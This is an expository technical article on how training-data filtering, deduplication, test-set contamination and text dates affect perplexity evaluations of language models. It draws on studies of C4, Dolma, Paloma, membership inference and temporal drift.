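C4's blocklist removed fewer than 8 percent of the pages but 21 percent of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 words and punctuation marks, more than three times the average in C4, presumably because longer pages are more likely to contain a listed word. Models predict better with more context, so losing these pages probably makes C4 a slightly harder test.

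Dodge and colleagues grouped a random sample of 100,000 removed pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31 percent of the pages, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. The team also checked 22 patterns for mentions of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that pages mentioning sexual orientation were the most likely to have been removed. They then read a sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". They found that 22 percent of the "lesbian" pages and 36 percent of the "gay" pages were neither offensive nor sexual, and several were about same-sex relationships or marriage. These figures are rough because the sample is small, and they also mean that most of the pages in it were the kind the list targets.

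The blocklist also removed a larger share of pages in some dialects than in others. A classifier developed on 60 million tweets assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42 percent of the pages in African American English and 32 percent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 percent of those in White-aligned English. African American English makes up just 0.07 percent of the pages in C4. Restoring the removed pages would raise that share only to about 0.11 percent, so most of the shortage must come from the crawl, the other rules, or a classifier that transfers poorly from tweets to web pages.

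Dodge and colleagues recommend against filtering with blocklists and expect models trained on blocklist-filtered data to do poorly on text by and about minorities. They audited the C4 corpus but did not examine any model's predictions. A score on C4's held-out split could not test this expectation, because the same blocklist removed pages from that split too.

### Dolma's rules

Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024), in *Dolma*, started from 25 Common Crawl snapshots made between 2020 and 2023. They kept pages that a language classifier scored at 0.5 or more for English. When they checked the classifier on English documents from nine countries, it kept every one. To filter for quality, they used the rules DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model and one rule from C4, about final punctuation, which they applied to paragraphs. They left out C4's curly-bracket rule and its blocklist.

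Dolma filters sentences with two classifiers rather than a blocklist. The classifiers, trained on labelled forum comments, score each sentence for hate and obscenity respectively. Dolma removes only the sentences that score above a threshold and keeps the rest of the page. A strict threshold removed 29 to 35 percent of the text, and a lenient one removed 5.5 to 7.3 percent. Models trained on the strictly filtered text generally did better on tasks, but the team chose the lenient threshold because they needed three trillion tokens.

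Dolma's code comes from GitHub, with filters that remove data files and the licence statements at the top of many source files. Licence text is nearly identical across files, so removing it should raise the average loss on the code. The Reddit filters drop comments that have under 500 characters or fewer than three votes. A held-out sample of Dolma's Reddit text therefore contains long, fairly popular comments and hardly any of the quick replies common on the site.

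Dolma also masks personal data. It replaces each email address, phone number or IP address with a special token on web pages that contain up to five of them, and drops pages with six or more. Masking makes the text more predictable for a model trained on the special tokens. Ten random digits of a phone number add at least 10 × ln 10 = 23 nats to the loss, whereas the mask after "call us on" should add very little. But a model not trained on the masks may assign them extremely low probability.

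Masking personal data hardly changes the average score, because it affects only 0.02 percent of the web pages. Even if each affected page had five masks and each mask added 30 nats to an outside model's loss, the average would rise by only 0.03 nats per page, spread over hundreds of tokens. Soldaini and colleagues found no difference in performance between models trained on masked text and those trained on text with the personal data removed. The effect could be larger on a domain full of contact details.

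### Formatting

Cleaning can also add things that no writer would type. WikiText-103 puts spaces around punctuation and prints "well-known" as "well @-@ known". A model trained on WikiText's own training set learns to predict this formatting, but a model trained on ordinary web pages assigns it low probability. When OpenAI tested GPT-2 in 2019, its researchers wrote rules to undo as much of this formatting as possible in the older test sets, which lowered GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points. Because the rules were reversible, each restored text corresponds to exactly one original, so its probability is also a valid score for the original. No rule can restore the rare words that WikiText replaces with an "unknown" symbol.

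Cleaning has a far larger effect on perplexity for academic papers. Magnusson and colleagues tested their C4 baseline on papers from two corpora whose contents overlap. Its perplexity was 14 on Dolma's version, which is cleaned prose, and 391,171 on RedPajama's version, which contains a lot of LaTeX markup. The tokenizer has only about 50,000 tokens, so guessing at random would have given a perplexity almost eight times lower than the RedPajama result.

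A model can do worse than random guessing because training lowers the probability of tokens that don't appear in the corpus as well as raising the probability of those that do. LaTeX is full of curly brackets, but C4 contains no pages with them, so the C4 baseline learned to assign them very low probability. Its score on RedPajama's papers reflects that low probability and is almost no evidence of how well it predicts scientific writing.

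### Domains that get worse with training

The same mechanism may explain why longer training sometimes makes a model worse at a domain. Magnusson and colleagues compared each of their baselines after about 20 billion and about 150 billion training tokens. The C4 baseline got worse on 65 domains and the mC4-en baseline on 43. The other four baselines combined had only six such cases.

The mC4-en baseline got worse on some domains, including one about dating and sexuality. Magnusson and colleagues suggest that content filters had blocked words common in such discussions. If a word never appears in training, its probability tends to fall as the model becomes more certain about everything else. A fall from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would add 4.6 nats to the loss each time the word occurred in the test.

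The Falcon RefinedWeb baseline was also trained only on Common Crawl but did not deteriorate in this way. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) describes screening pages by address, using a blocklist of 4.6 million websites and a score for suspicious words in the address. A sexual health page whose text contained a word from C4's word blocklist would pass. This fits the suggestion about content filters, but the evidence is weak because the corpora differ in many other ways. A direct test would train one model on C4 and another on the version that Dodge and colleagues published without the word blocklist.

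RefinedWeb's curators also removed Wikipedia and other well-known sources so that developers could combine the corpus with curated collections. Perplexity on its held-out split therefore doesn't directly measure how well a model predicts encyclopedia articles, although they are among the most common texts in other web corpora.

### Judging a filter

Curators cannot choose between filters by comparing perplexity on each filter's own held-out split, because some filters keep text that is easier to predict. A filter that kept only weather reports, for example, would give a low perplexity. Testing every model on the same text solves this problem, but that text has usually been filtered too. A test on C4 favours filters that resemble C4's.

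Raffel and colleagues judged their filters by task performance. They trained T5 on C4 and on a version of C4 with only the language filter, using about 34 billion tokens each time. The model trained on the less filtered text did worse on all seven groups of tasks. The score fell from 71.4 to 68.0 on SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests, but by only 0.1 points on summarization.

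For Dolma, Soldaini and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters and measured both task performance and perplexity, the latter mainly on Paloma's sources. By both measures, C4's punctuation rule alone did better than either the full set of C4 rules or the Gopher rules, and combining the punctuation rule with the Gopher rules did best. They still based their decisions primarily on the tasks.

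Perplexity and task scores ranked models differently in research on data pruning, which means training on only the most useful part of a corpus. In *Perplexed by Perplexity*, Ankner, Blakeney and colleagues (2024) trained a small 125-million-parameter reference model on part of a corpus and used it to compute the perplexity of every remaining document. They then trained larger models on the documents with low, medium or high perplexity. Keeping the half with the highest perplexity worked best for the Pile, and keeping the middle half worked best for Dolma. The table shows the results for one-billion-parameter models. The task score averages 33 question-answering tests, with random guessing at 0 and perfect answers at 100.

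| Training data | Perplexity on the original test split | Task score |
|---|---|---|
| The Pile, unpruned | 7.83 | 13.73 |
| The Pile, high-perplexity half | 8.51 | 15.62 |
| Dolma, unpruned | 13.53 | 13.84 |
| Dolma, middle half | 14.33 | 15.35 |

In experiments by Ankner and colleagues, pruning the training data raised the loss by 0.08 nats per token on the Pile and 0.06 on Dolma, yet the models answered more questions correctly. They conclude that researchers should judge pruning by performance on tasks, because a model trained on pruned text is a biased estimator of the original corpus. They trained models on both pruned and raw text but measured loss only on raw text. Half of the test documents are of a kind the pruned model never saw, so its somewhat higher loss is expected and does not show that it predicts the kinds of text it was trained on any worse.

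The gain on tasks also varied. Scores for symbolic problem solving fell with pruning in all four comparisons, most sharply from 4.88 to 2.91 for a three-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile. The average gain was only 0.59 points for the model of the same size trained on Dolma.

Advice on how large a reference model to use for pruning can depend on whether the results are judged by perplexity or by task performance. *When Less is More* (2023) used perplexity and found that larger reference models select better data. Models trained on data selected by a 52-billion-parameter reference model reached a perplexity 2.2 percent lower than the best result with a 124-million-parameter one. Ankner and colleagues measured task performance and found that a small reference model was good enough to improve a model 24 times its size.

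Pruning the training data can also lower perplexity. In *Measuring Sample Importance in Data Pruning for Language Models* (2024), a model of 125 million parameters trained on three billion tokens of C4 had a perplexity of 90.2 on the One Billion Word benchmark. Pruning 40 percent of the training data with an entropy-based score lowered perplexity to 84.0, whereas pruning the same amount at random raised it to 93.7. This does not contradict Ankner and colleagues, because the test text was news from another corpus rather than a sample of everything in C4.

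Task scores have a similar weakness to perplexity because they also improve when the training text resembles the test. When Raffel and colleagues replaced C4 with Wikipedia and a collection of books, T5's exact-match score on a reading test called MultiRC rose from 25.8 to 50.9. The largest share of MultiRC's passages comes from fiction, and the test accounted for almost all of the new corpus's lead over C4 on SuperGLUE.

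## Has the model already seen the held-out text?

A random split keeps a held-out page out of the training data, but it doesn't keep out copies of that page. News sites print the same agency story, shops fill one template with thousands of product names, and bloggers quote the same speeches. C4's split puts roughly one page in a thousand into the validation set and the rest into training. If a validation page has a single copy, that copy has about a 99.9 percent chance of being in the training set.

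Common Crawl adds more copies by revisiting the same addresses. Soldaini and colleagues removed repeats from Dolma's web text in three passes. Dropping repeated addresses removed 53.2 percent of the documents, and dropping identical documents removed 14.9 percent of those left. The last pass deleted the 18.7 percent of paragraphs that were repeats, such as the byline under every article by one author. All three passes require an exact match, so a copy at another address survives if a few words in each paragraph differ.

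### Duplicates in C4 and other corpora

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) measured the overlap between training and validation text in four corpora by searching for exact and approximate copies.

To find exact copies, they joined each corpus into one long string and alphabetically sorted all its suffixes, where a suffix is the text from some position to the end. Sorting puts suffixes that begin with the same passage next to each other, so a single scan of the list finds every repeat. For example, the sorted suffixes of "banana" are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", and the neighbours "ana" and "anana" show that "ana" occurs twice. They counted only matches of at least 50 tokens.

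For approximate copies, they used a method called MinHash. It treats each document as a set of five-word sequences and defines the similarity s of two documents as the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences in both together. Comparing every pair of pages in C4 would take far too long, so MinHash gives each document a signature of 9,000 numbers, constructed so that any one number agrees between two documents with probability s. The numbers form 450 groups of 20, and a pair becomes a candidate if all 20 numbers agree in at least one group:

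P(candidate) = 1 − (1 − s²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

The probability that two documents become a candidate pair is 99.5 percent for a similarity of 0.8, 30 percent for 0.7 and 0.04 percent for 0.5. The team then compared the candidates token by token and kept the pairs in which a few edits would turn one document into the other.

| Corpus | Validation documents with a near-duplicate in training | Validation tokens in a 50-token passage that also occurs in training |
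|---|---|---|
| C4 | 4.60% | 1.38% |
| RealNews (news pages from Common Crawl) | 14.35% | 3.37% |
| One Billion Word | 4.92% | 0.019% |
| Wiki-40B (English Wikipedia) | 0.72% | 0.67% |

One Billion Word's documents are single sentences, and 90 percent of them have fewer than 50 tokens, so the exact search finds almost nothing there. In C4, much of the remaining duplication comes from templates. For example, two pages advertise flights in the same words except for the cities, countries and months. The largest cluster of near-duplicates has 250,933 pages. One garbled 61-word passage about wedding designs occurs 61,036 times in the training data and 61 times in the validation set. C4's rule against repeated three-sentence passages presumably missed it because it is shorter than three full sentences.

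### What the copies do to perplexity

Lee and colleagues scored three existing models separately on validation documents with and without a near-duplicate in their training data.

| Model and test set | All documents | Duplicated | Unique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer-XL on One Billion Word | 21.77 | 10.11 | 23.58 |
| GROVER-Base on RealNews | 15.44 | 13.77 | 15.73 |
| GROVER-XL on RealNews | 9.15 | 7.68 | 9.45 |

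Scoring only the unique documents raises perplexity by 8 percent for Transformer-XL and by 2 to 3 percent for the two GROVER models. The difference in loss between duplicated and unique documents is 0.21 nats for the larger GROVER model and 0.13 nats for the smaller one, so leaked text can also exaggerate the benefit of model size.

These gaps overstate the effect of memorization if duplicated text is easier to predict anyway, as templates probably are. Lee and colleagues therefore trained models on C4 and on two deduplicated versions of it, deleting the training copy of any validation page that had one. The models trained on deduplicated text had clearly higher perplexity on the duplicated validation pages than the model trained on the original C4. All the models were tested on the same pages, so easier text cannot explain the difference. The models scored about the same on the unique pages,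 and also on the whole validation set, since fewer than 5 percent of its pages had copies.

Deduplication can also raise the loss for a reason unrelated to leaks. In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million tokens of deduplicated C4 had a higher loss on the regular validation set than models trained on ordinary C4. A sample of that size is less than a thousandth of the corpus, so it could have contained copies of only a few validation pages. More likely, the loss was higher because the deduplicated sample contained fewer of the templates that remained in the validation set.

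No method removes every copy. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated C4 memorize less, but attributes what they still memorize to copies deduplication missed. Any search fast enough for hundreds of gigabytes has to use a simple definition of a duplicate, so it misses copies that other reasonable definitions would catch.

### Paloma's decontamination

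Decontamination means removing from the training data any text that also occurs in the test data. Magnusson and colleagues did this for Paloma's six baselines as follows:

1. Split the test documents into paragraphs and ignore any with fewer than 13 words, because short strings often match by coincidence.
2. Enter the remaining paragraphs into a Bloom filter, a compact record of which items belong to a set.
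3. Look up every paragraph of the training corpus in the filter.
4. If any paragraph matches, delete the entire training document.

A Bloom filter is a long row of bits that all start at 0. Several hash functions turn each test paragraph into positions in the row, and the filter sets the bits there to 1. To look up a training paragraph, the program computes its positions the same way and reports a match if all of those bits are 1. An exact copy always matches. A different paragraph matches only if the test paragraphs happen to have set all its bits, which has a probability of about 0.8 percent with ten bits per stored paragraph and 0.007 percent with twenty. Such a false match removes a clean document from the training data. The filter is small and quick to query, so it can handle corpora of trillions of tokens.

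Because the team left code out of the procedure, Paloma's results on programming languages may include leaked text.

The share of training documents that the procedure removed ranged from 0.002 percent for mC4-en to 2.753 percent for The Pile. A low rate doesn't mean that little of the test text had leaked. In C4, 4.6 percent of validation pages have a near-duplicate in the training set, which is a thousand times larger than the validation set. If each of those pages had one copy, deleting the copies would remove only 0.0046 percent of the training documents.

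Paragraph matching misses any copy that differs by even a word, so both flight advertisements would pass. It also misses a quotation inside a longer paragraph, or a copy with different line breaks. *Gaperon* (2025), which describes a family of French and English models, reports that an exact search often misses web copies of questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, because their formatting differs. Exact matching also misses translations, as *MultiSynt/MT* (2026) points out.

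Paraphrases are even harder to find. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) searched part of OLMo 3's training data using text embeddings and estimated that 4 items in 10,000 duplicated the meaning of a test item. Fine-tuning models on artificial duplicates at that rate raised their scores by 10 to 11 percentage points on other questions from the same reasoning test. Paraphrases probably affect perplexity less than benchmark scores, because perplexity depends on the exact words.

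### Text seen only once

An exact copy in the training data may also make little difference if it appeared only once among trillions of tokens. The best evidence comes from research on membership inference, the task of inferring from a model's outputs whether a given text was in its training data. The simplest test classifies a text as training data if the model's loss on it is low. Researchers usually report the AUC, which for this test is the probability that a random training text has a lower loss than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect separation.

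Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) used the Pythia models to compare training and held-out text from The Pile in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* For the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, the loss test had an AUC of 0.513 on The Pile as a whole and 0.516 on Wikipedia. None of four more elaborate tests reached 0.6 in any domain except GitHub.

The near-chance results could mean that one exposure leaves little trace, or that the held-out text already overlapped with the training data. On average, 32.5 percent of the seven-word sequences in held-out Wikipedia text also occurred in the training data, as did 76.9 percent of those in GitHub text. When Duan and colleagues kept only the held-out texts with at most 20 percent overlap, the loss test's AUC rose to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers. But texts with so little overlap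 are unusual, and they may be harder to predict for that reason alone. The near-chance results therefore don't show that a held-out split is free of leaks.

Inserting text into the training data at random avoids this ambiguity. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) removed existing copies of passages from a training corpus, then inserted each passage between 0 and 256 times. The table gives the AUC of the loss test for a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens.

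| Copies in training | Book passages | Invented biographies | MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.539 | 0.538 | 0.529 |
| 4 | 0.556 | 0.652 | 0.628 |
| 16 | 0.732 | 0.897 | 0.857 |
| 64 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 256 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Memorization was weaker when Wei and colleagues spread the same insertions over 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, and stronger in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter model. When they inserted the passages only in the first quarter of training, the 1-billion-parameter model had forgotten them by the end.

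The signal is also weak in the strongest tests on web text. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained thousands of models on random parts of C4. For each page, they compared the loss of the model under test with the losses of 128 others, some of which had been trained on that page. This corrects for how hard the page is to predict. When they scaled the amount of data to the model's size and trained for one pass, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size. It was 0.553 for the largest model, which had about a billion parameters. Training for ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797 for a model with 140 million parameters.

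But an AUC near 0.5 means only that the effect of having seen a passage is small compared with the natural differences between texts. If the losses of seen and unseen passages follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3 nats, an AUC of 0.539 would mean that seen passages have an average advantage of about 0.04 nats. A model that had trained once on an entire test set would then have a perplexity about 4 percent too low on it, enough to reverse the order of two similar models.

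### One copy of a test set

A more alarming result comes from Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*. They trained models of 34 to 344 million parameters on web text with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which contains 5,000 competition problems with solutions. They then fitted a curve to the loss on the solutions as a function of training compute C:

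loss = E + C₀ · C^(−α)

E is the loss that the curve approaches with unlimited compute. It was 3.594 nats without contamination and 0.0347 with 316 copies in the training data. With a single copy, almost all the models had a loss below 3.594, so by this estimate one copy lowered the loss more than unlimited compute would have without contamination.

That estimate extrapolates from five small models. A loss of 3.594 nats is a perplexity of 36, which is implausibly high as a limit for worked solutions to mathematics problems. The test set, at about 1.4 million tokens, was also large relative to the training data. One copy made up 0.2 percent of the smallest model's data and 0.02 percent of the largest's. In a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, its share would be more than 2,000 times smaller than in the largest model's data. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that training for longer on fresh text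 weakened the effect.

Schaeffer and colleagues note that their result may contradict the weak signals that Hayes and colleagues found, and leave the question open. The difference may partly be because a small model trained on a copy of MATH also learns what competition solutions look like, which would lower its loss even on solutions it had never seen. Schaeffer and colleagues tested for general learning by rewording the problems or changing their numbers, and accuracy fell back to the level of clean models. But models trained with only one copy answered almost none of the original problems correctly, so this test cannot show whether their lower loss came from memorization or from familiarity with such solutions.

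### Models with secret training data

Most developers of leading models don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it for test text. C4's validation split is public, and its pages come from Common Crawl, so even a developer who has never used C4 may have collected the same pages.

An evaluator can compare the model's loss on C4's validation pages with its loss on C4's training pages. This comparison can detect small differences because it pools many documents, and *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) showed that weak signals become usable when pooled this way. A lower loss on the training pages would suggest that the developer trained on C4 and left out at least some of the validation pages. Equal losses could mean that the model saw both sets or neither. To tell which, the evaluator needs similar pages that the model cannot have seen. Newly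 written pages meet that condition, but they are more recent than C4's.

A low score on C4's validation split therefore shows that a secretly trained model predicts those pages well, but not how much of that is due to memorization. Its perplexity is probably somewhat higher on fresh pages of the same kind. If the model saw each page about once, the difference may be only a few percent, although none of these experiments used a model close to the size of the leading ones. The difference could be much larger if the developer kept repeated crawls of the same pages or trained on them several times. So a lead of a few percent over another such model is weak evidence of better prediction. A much larger lead is harder to explain by single exposures, but heavy repetition could still produce it.

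Magnusson and colleagues advise researchers to state which factors they did not control. For a model with secret training data, the accurate label for its score is "perplexity on C4's validation set, overlap with training data unknown", since only the developer can say whether the text was held out.

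## What difference does the date of the text make?

A model cannot have trained on text written after its training data ended, so testing on such text avoids most leaks. It also tests how well the model handles new names and events, which appear in the text people use models on after training. A random split doesn't test this, because it takes its training and test pages from the same period. A model tested on a report about an election, for example, has usually trained on other reports about the same election.

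Measuring the effect of the date takes some care. Text from one year may be harder for every model to predict than text from another, and a page that a crawler fetched in 2023 may have been written in 2015.

### Training only on the past

Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *Mind the Gap*, compared two models on the same 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand for each month. One model trained only on documents up to September 2017. The control trained on the same amount of text but on the most recent documents, including many from 2018 and 2019 that were not in the test set. Both were Transformers with 287 million parameters. The team used a public news crawl called WMT, a larger news corpus of their own called CustomNews, and abstracts from the preprint archive arXiv. The table gives the perplexity per word.

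| Collection | Control's training documents from 2018–2019 | Control | Trained only on the past | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The increase in perplexity grew with the time between the training data and the test month in all three collections. Lazaridou and colleagues tracked the difference between the two models because the raw perplexity of a single model also varies with the length of the documents in each month. They found the same pattern for earlier test years, for training data that ended as early as September 2012, and for German news, where perplexity rose by 15.2 percent.

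Some of the control's advantage may come from overlap between its training text and the test text rather than from up-to-date knowledge. The team removed near-duplicates, but two newspapers can still quote the same speech at length. The increase was largest for CustomNews, where more than a third of the control's training documents came from the test period.

Perplexity rose fastest on proper nouns and numbers. The model predicted names such as "Bolsonaro" and "Khashoggi" poorly, and perplexity rose faster on politics and sport than on lifestyle topics. Lazaridou and colleagues also identified 287 "emerging new words", such as "Novichok" and "Ardern". These words occurred at least 50 times in the test set and were either absent from the training data or at least five times rarer there. The model trained on older text had a perplexity of 110 on these words, compared with 22 on all words.

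But emerging words make up less than 1 percent of the test text. Even if the control had predicted them as well as it predicted average words, they would explain only about a sixth of the gap on WMT. Most of the gap must come from small losses on more ordinary words, and the team did find that common nouns drove the overall trend.

Context makes up for some of the missing knowledge. The first time an emerging word appeared in a document, the model's perplexity on it was 695. The second time, it was 76 if the first mention was still in the model's memory and 2,719 if it was not. Scoring a document in short, separate windows can therefore make an old model look more outdated than it is.

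A larger model, with 448 million parameters, had 5.5 percent lower perplexity overall, but its perplexity rose at about the same rate over time. By late 2019, the smaller control outperformed it on both news collections.

Updating the model on each test document after scoring it helped more, at least on scientific text. Perplexity on the abstracts fell from 23.07 to 20.98, below the control's, but on WMT it fell only from 22.45 to 22.17. Updating also made the model worse at predicting older text.

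Old training data makes models worse at some tasks but not others. Models with older data correctly answered fewer questions about who held a government office in 2019. But when models were given news articles from 2009 and asked questions about them, those trained on text up to the end of 2008 scored the same as those trained on text up to the end of 2009.

### Eleven years of monthly crawls

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on web text. Their TiC-LM benchmark contains 2.9 trillion tokens from 114 monthly Common Crawl snapshots, dated May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the first month, then continued training it on each later month in turn. About once a year, they scored the current version on held-out pages from different months.

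The results form a matrix with a row for each training month and a column for each test month. To allow for months that are harder to predict, the team subtracted the loss of a reference model of the same size, trained on all the months together:

R(i, j) = L(i, j) − L*(j)

When the model trained up to month i is tested on text from month j, its loss is L(i, j), and the reference model's loss on the same text is L*(j). The table gives average values of R in nats per token, for a run with 440 billion training tokens in total. A negative value means the model did better than the reference.

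| Test text | Older than the latest training month | Same period | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| All web pages | 0.082 | −0.011 | 0.145 |
| News pages | 0.071 | −0.001 | 0.099 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.029 | 0.015 | 0.059 |
| PyTorch documentation | −0.020 | −0.002 | 0.175 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.054 | 0.070 | 0.065 |

For web pages overall, loss was 0.156 nats higher on newer text than on text from the same month, so perplexity was 17 percent higher. The time gap averaged roughly four years, so loss rose by about 0.04 nats per year and perplexity by about 4 percent.

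The loss was also higher on older text, because the model had partly forgotten the earlier months of its training data. When Li and colleagues filled half of each month's training with data from earlier months, the average R for older text fell from 0.082 to 0.007, while the average for newer text hardly changed, at 0.151. A developer can therefore prevent most forgetting by reusing old crawls, but cannot train a model on pages that have not been written yet.

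Model size again made little difference. In shorter runs with 220 billion tokens, the average for newer text was 0.154 for the 1-billion-parameter model and 0.161 for the 3-billion-parameter model, each relative to a reference model of the same size.

Comparing the effects of older and newer training data fairly requires a separate model for each year, trained only on that year's text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) does this for three corpora made from Common Crawl: Nemotron-CC, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline. For every test year, it compares each model with the one trained on that year. The extra loss grew smoothly with the gap between training and test years, and it was greater when the training data were older than the test text than when they were newer. One likely reason is that old pages stay online, so a crawl from 2022 still contains many pages from 2015.

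In TiC-LM, news aged more slowly than the web as a whole, perhaps partly because the crawl itself changed. For example, the shares of news and Wikipedia pages dropped sharply in 2017. Monthly snapshots differ in which sites they include and how their pages look, as well as in what people were writing about, so the rate of 0.04 nats per year probably partly reflects changes in crawling.

How quickly a model ages also depends on the subject. PyTorch, a machine-learning library first released in 2016, changes quickly, and old models predicted its newer documentation badly. NumPy, a numerical library that dates from 1995, changes slowly. Models got better at predicting its documentation until the 2016 crawls, then lost some of that improvement. Similarly, recent training data helped with answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programmers, while crawls from before February 2016 helped most with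 answers on the mathematics forum.

### The date of a crawl and the date of writing

A crawl's date is only the latest possible date for the text in it. In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used perplexity to find out how old the text in a model's training data is. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured perplexity on the first 512 tokens of each version. They call the month with the lowest average perplexity the model's "effective cutoff" for Wikipedia.

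Models trained on The Pile had an effective cutoff of March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that The Pile's curators included three times. RedPajama's model trained on a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but its effective cutoff was in mid-2019. Falcon-RW's training data included crawls up to February 2023 but no pages from Wikipedia's own site. It still had an effective cutoff of around January 2020, because other websites republish Wikipedia articles.

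Cheng and colleagues then searched the training data for copies of the articles. More than 80 percent of the copies in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023. New crawls had brought in old versions, and deduplication had missed many copies that differed only in things like spacing or citation numbers. Deduplication can also remove copies that a curator included on purpose. When the team tested Pythia models trained on a deduplicated version of The Pile, the effective cutoff was earlier and less distinct because the extra copies of the March 2020 version were gone.

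For news, the effective cutoff was closer to the stated one. On *New York Times* articles grouped by month of publication, the perplexity of models trained on The Pile rose in early 2020, when The Pile's last crawl ended. Newspapers seldom revise old articles, so fewer versions of each one exist.

An effective cutoff can therefore be years earlier than the newest text in the training data. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) compared the two dates for 13 base models and found an average difference of 2.71 years. For OLMo 2 7B, the training data ended in December 2023, but perplexity was lowest on Wikipedia from September 2018. They also tested a method that uses the first year in which a model continues "In [year] there" with "is" or "will" more often than with "was". That year differed from the end of the training data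 by only 0.85 years on average.

The perplexity method finds the version of a source that a model fits best, whereas van Adrichem and colleagues were looking for the end of the training data. A model trained on text up to 2023 can still fit the 2018 version of Wikipedia best, so a different result from theirs does not make the perplexity method wrong.

These findings affect how to read TiC-LM, which sorts pages by crawl date. Many of its test pages for 2024 were written earlier, and the training data of a model trained on crawls up to 2022 may include some of them. A model's fit probably declines faster on newly written text than on newly crawled text.

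The date of the events in a text can matter separately from the date of writing. *Lüshi-1840* (2026) tests models of classical Chinese with an 1840 cutoff on histories compiled after that year that cover events from before and after it. All of this text is new to the models, but only part of it describes unfamiliar events. To allow for differences in difficulty, the paper divides the models' bits per character by those of Qwen2.5-7B, a modern model. Similarly, a web page about Napoleon written today may be little harder for an old model than one from ten years ago.

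### Comparing an old model with a new one

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, rebuilt C4 for 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, leaving out pages that Common Crawl collected after each of those years. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on each version. They then trained each model further on five tasks involving news, tweets and scientific papers, and tested it on examples from different years rather than measuring perplexity.

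On average, scores fell by 0.41 points for each year between the pretraining data and the test, even though every model also trained on task examples from various years. Scores fell faster when the test was newer than the model, but the 2022 model also did worse than earlier ones on tests from the Obama years. For models with 20 million parameters, scores fell by an average of only 0.08 points per year, and some individual results were not statistically significant. Longpre and colleagues suggest that such small models may lack the capacity to use subtle signs of a text's date.

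Newer versions of C4 also contained more characters outside the basic English set and scored lower on a quality classifier. Applying C4's recipe to a new crawl therefore changes more than the date of the test text.

Ranking models of different ages on a single test set is therefore risky. C4's held-out pages come from April 2019. A model whose data ended in 2017 has to predict two years of unfamiliar news. A model from 2026 has probably trained on several crawls from around 2019 and may have seen the test pages themselves.

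A model newer than the test text seems to have only slightly worse perplexity on it if the developer keeps old crawls. Li and colleagues also retrained models from scratch about every two years on all the months available at the time. These models came within 0.003 nats of the reference model on average for text older than their training cutoffs, but were 0.163 nats worse on newer text. A single test set therefore tends to favour the newer model, especially if the text is more recent than the older model's training data.

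Chatbot output can also distort perplexity on recent test sets, because web pages include a growing amount of it since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. It is usually easier to predict than human writing, because a chatbot mostly produces words to which it gives a high probability. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.5 nats per token on human-written pages and 1.5 on machine-written pages. If a fifth of the tokens in a new test set are machine-written, the average loss is 2.3, and the perplexity is 10.0 instead of 12.2. The model would seem to have improved, although it predicts human writing no better than before.

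Newer models may also have an advantage over older ones on recent web text, since they have trained on the output of chatbots like those that wrote some of it. Their lower perplexity could then come from exposure to chatbot writing.

Filters could increase the share of model-generated text. The quality classifier behind DCLM-Baseline was trained partly on examples generated by models such as GPT-4, so it may favour pages that resemble them. Li and colleagues left this classifier out of TiC-LM because its training examples came from all periods, and using it would have let later data influence the selection of text for earlier months. Most of TiC-LM's months also predate ChatGPT, so chatbot output cannot explain much of the ageing it measures. Chatbot output could have a much larger effect in a test set from 2026.

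The safest way to avoid machine-written text is to use pages from before 2022, but current models are more likely to have been trained on those pages than on newer ones. Newly written text from known human authors would avoid both problems, but it would not be a random sample of the web.

### Tests on text written after the cutoff

Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, used 14 open models to compress text from 83 months, January 2017 to November 2023. They report the compressed size as a percentage of the original, where one percent equals 0.08 bits per byte.

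The results for BBC news closely followed the models' training cutoffs. Meta's LLaMA and Llama-2 models performed about equally well on articles up to January 2020. LLaMA, whose training data came mostly from crawls between 2017 and 2020, then got worse. Llama-2 stayed level until its cutoff in September 2022.

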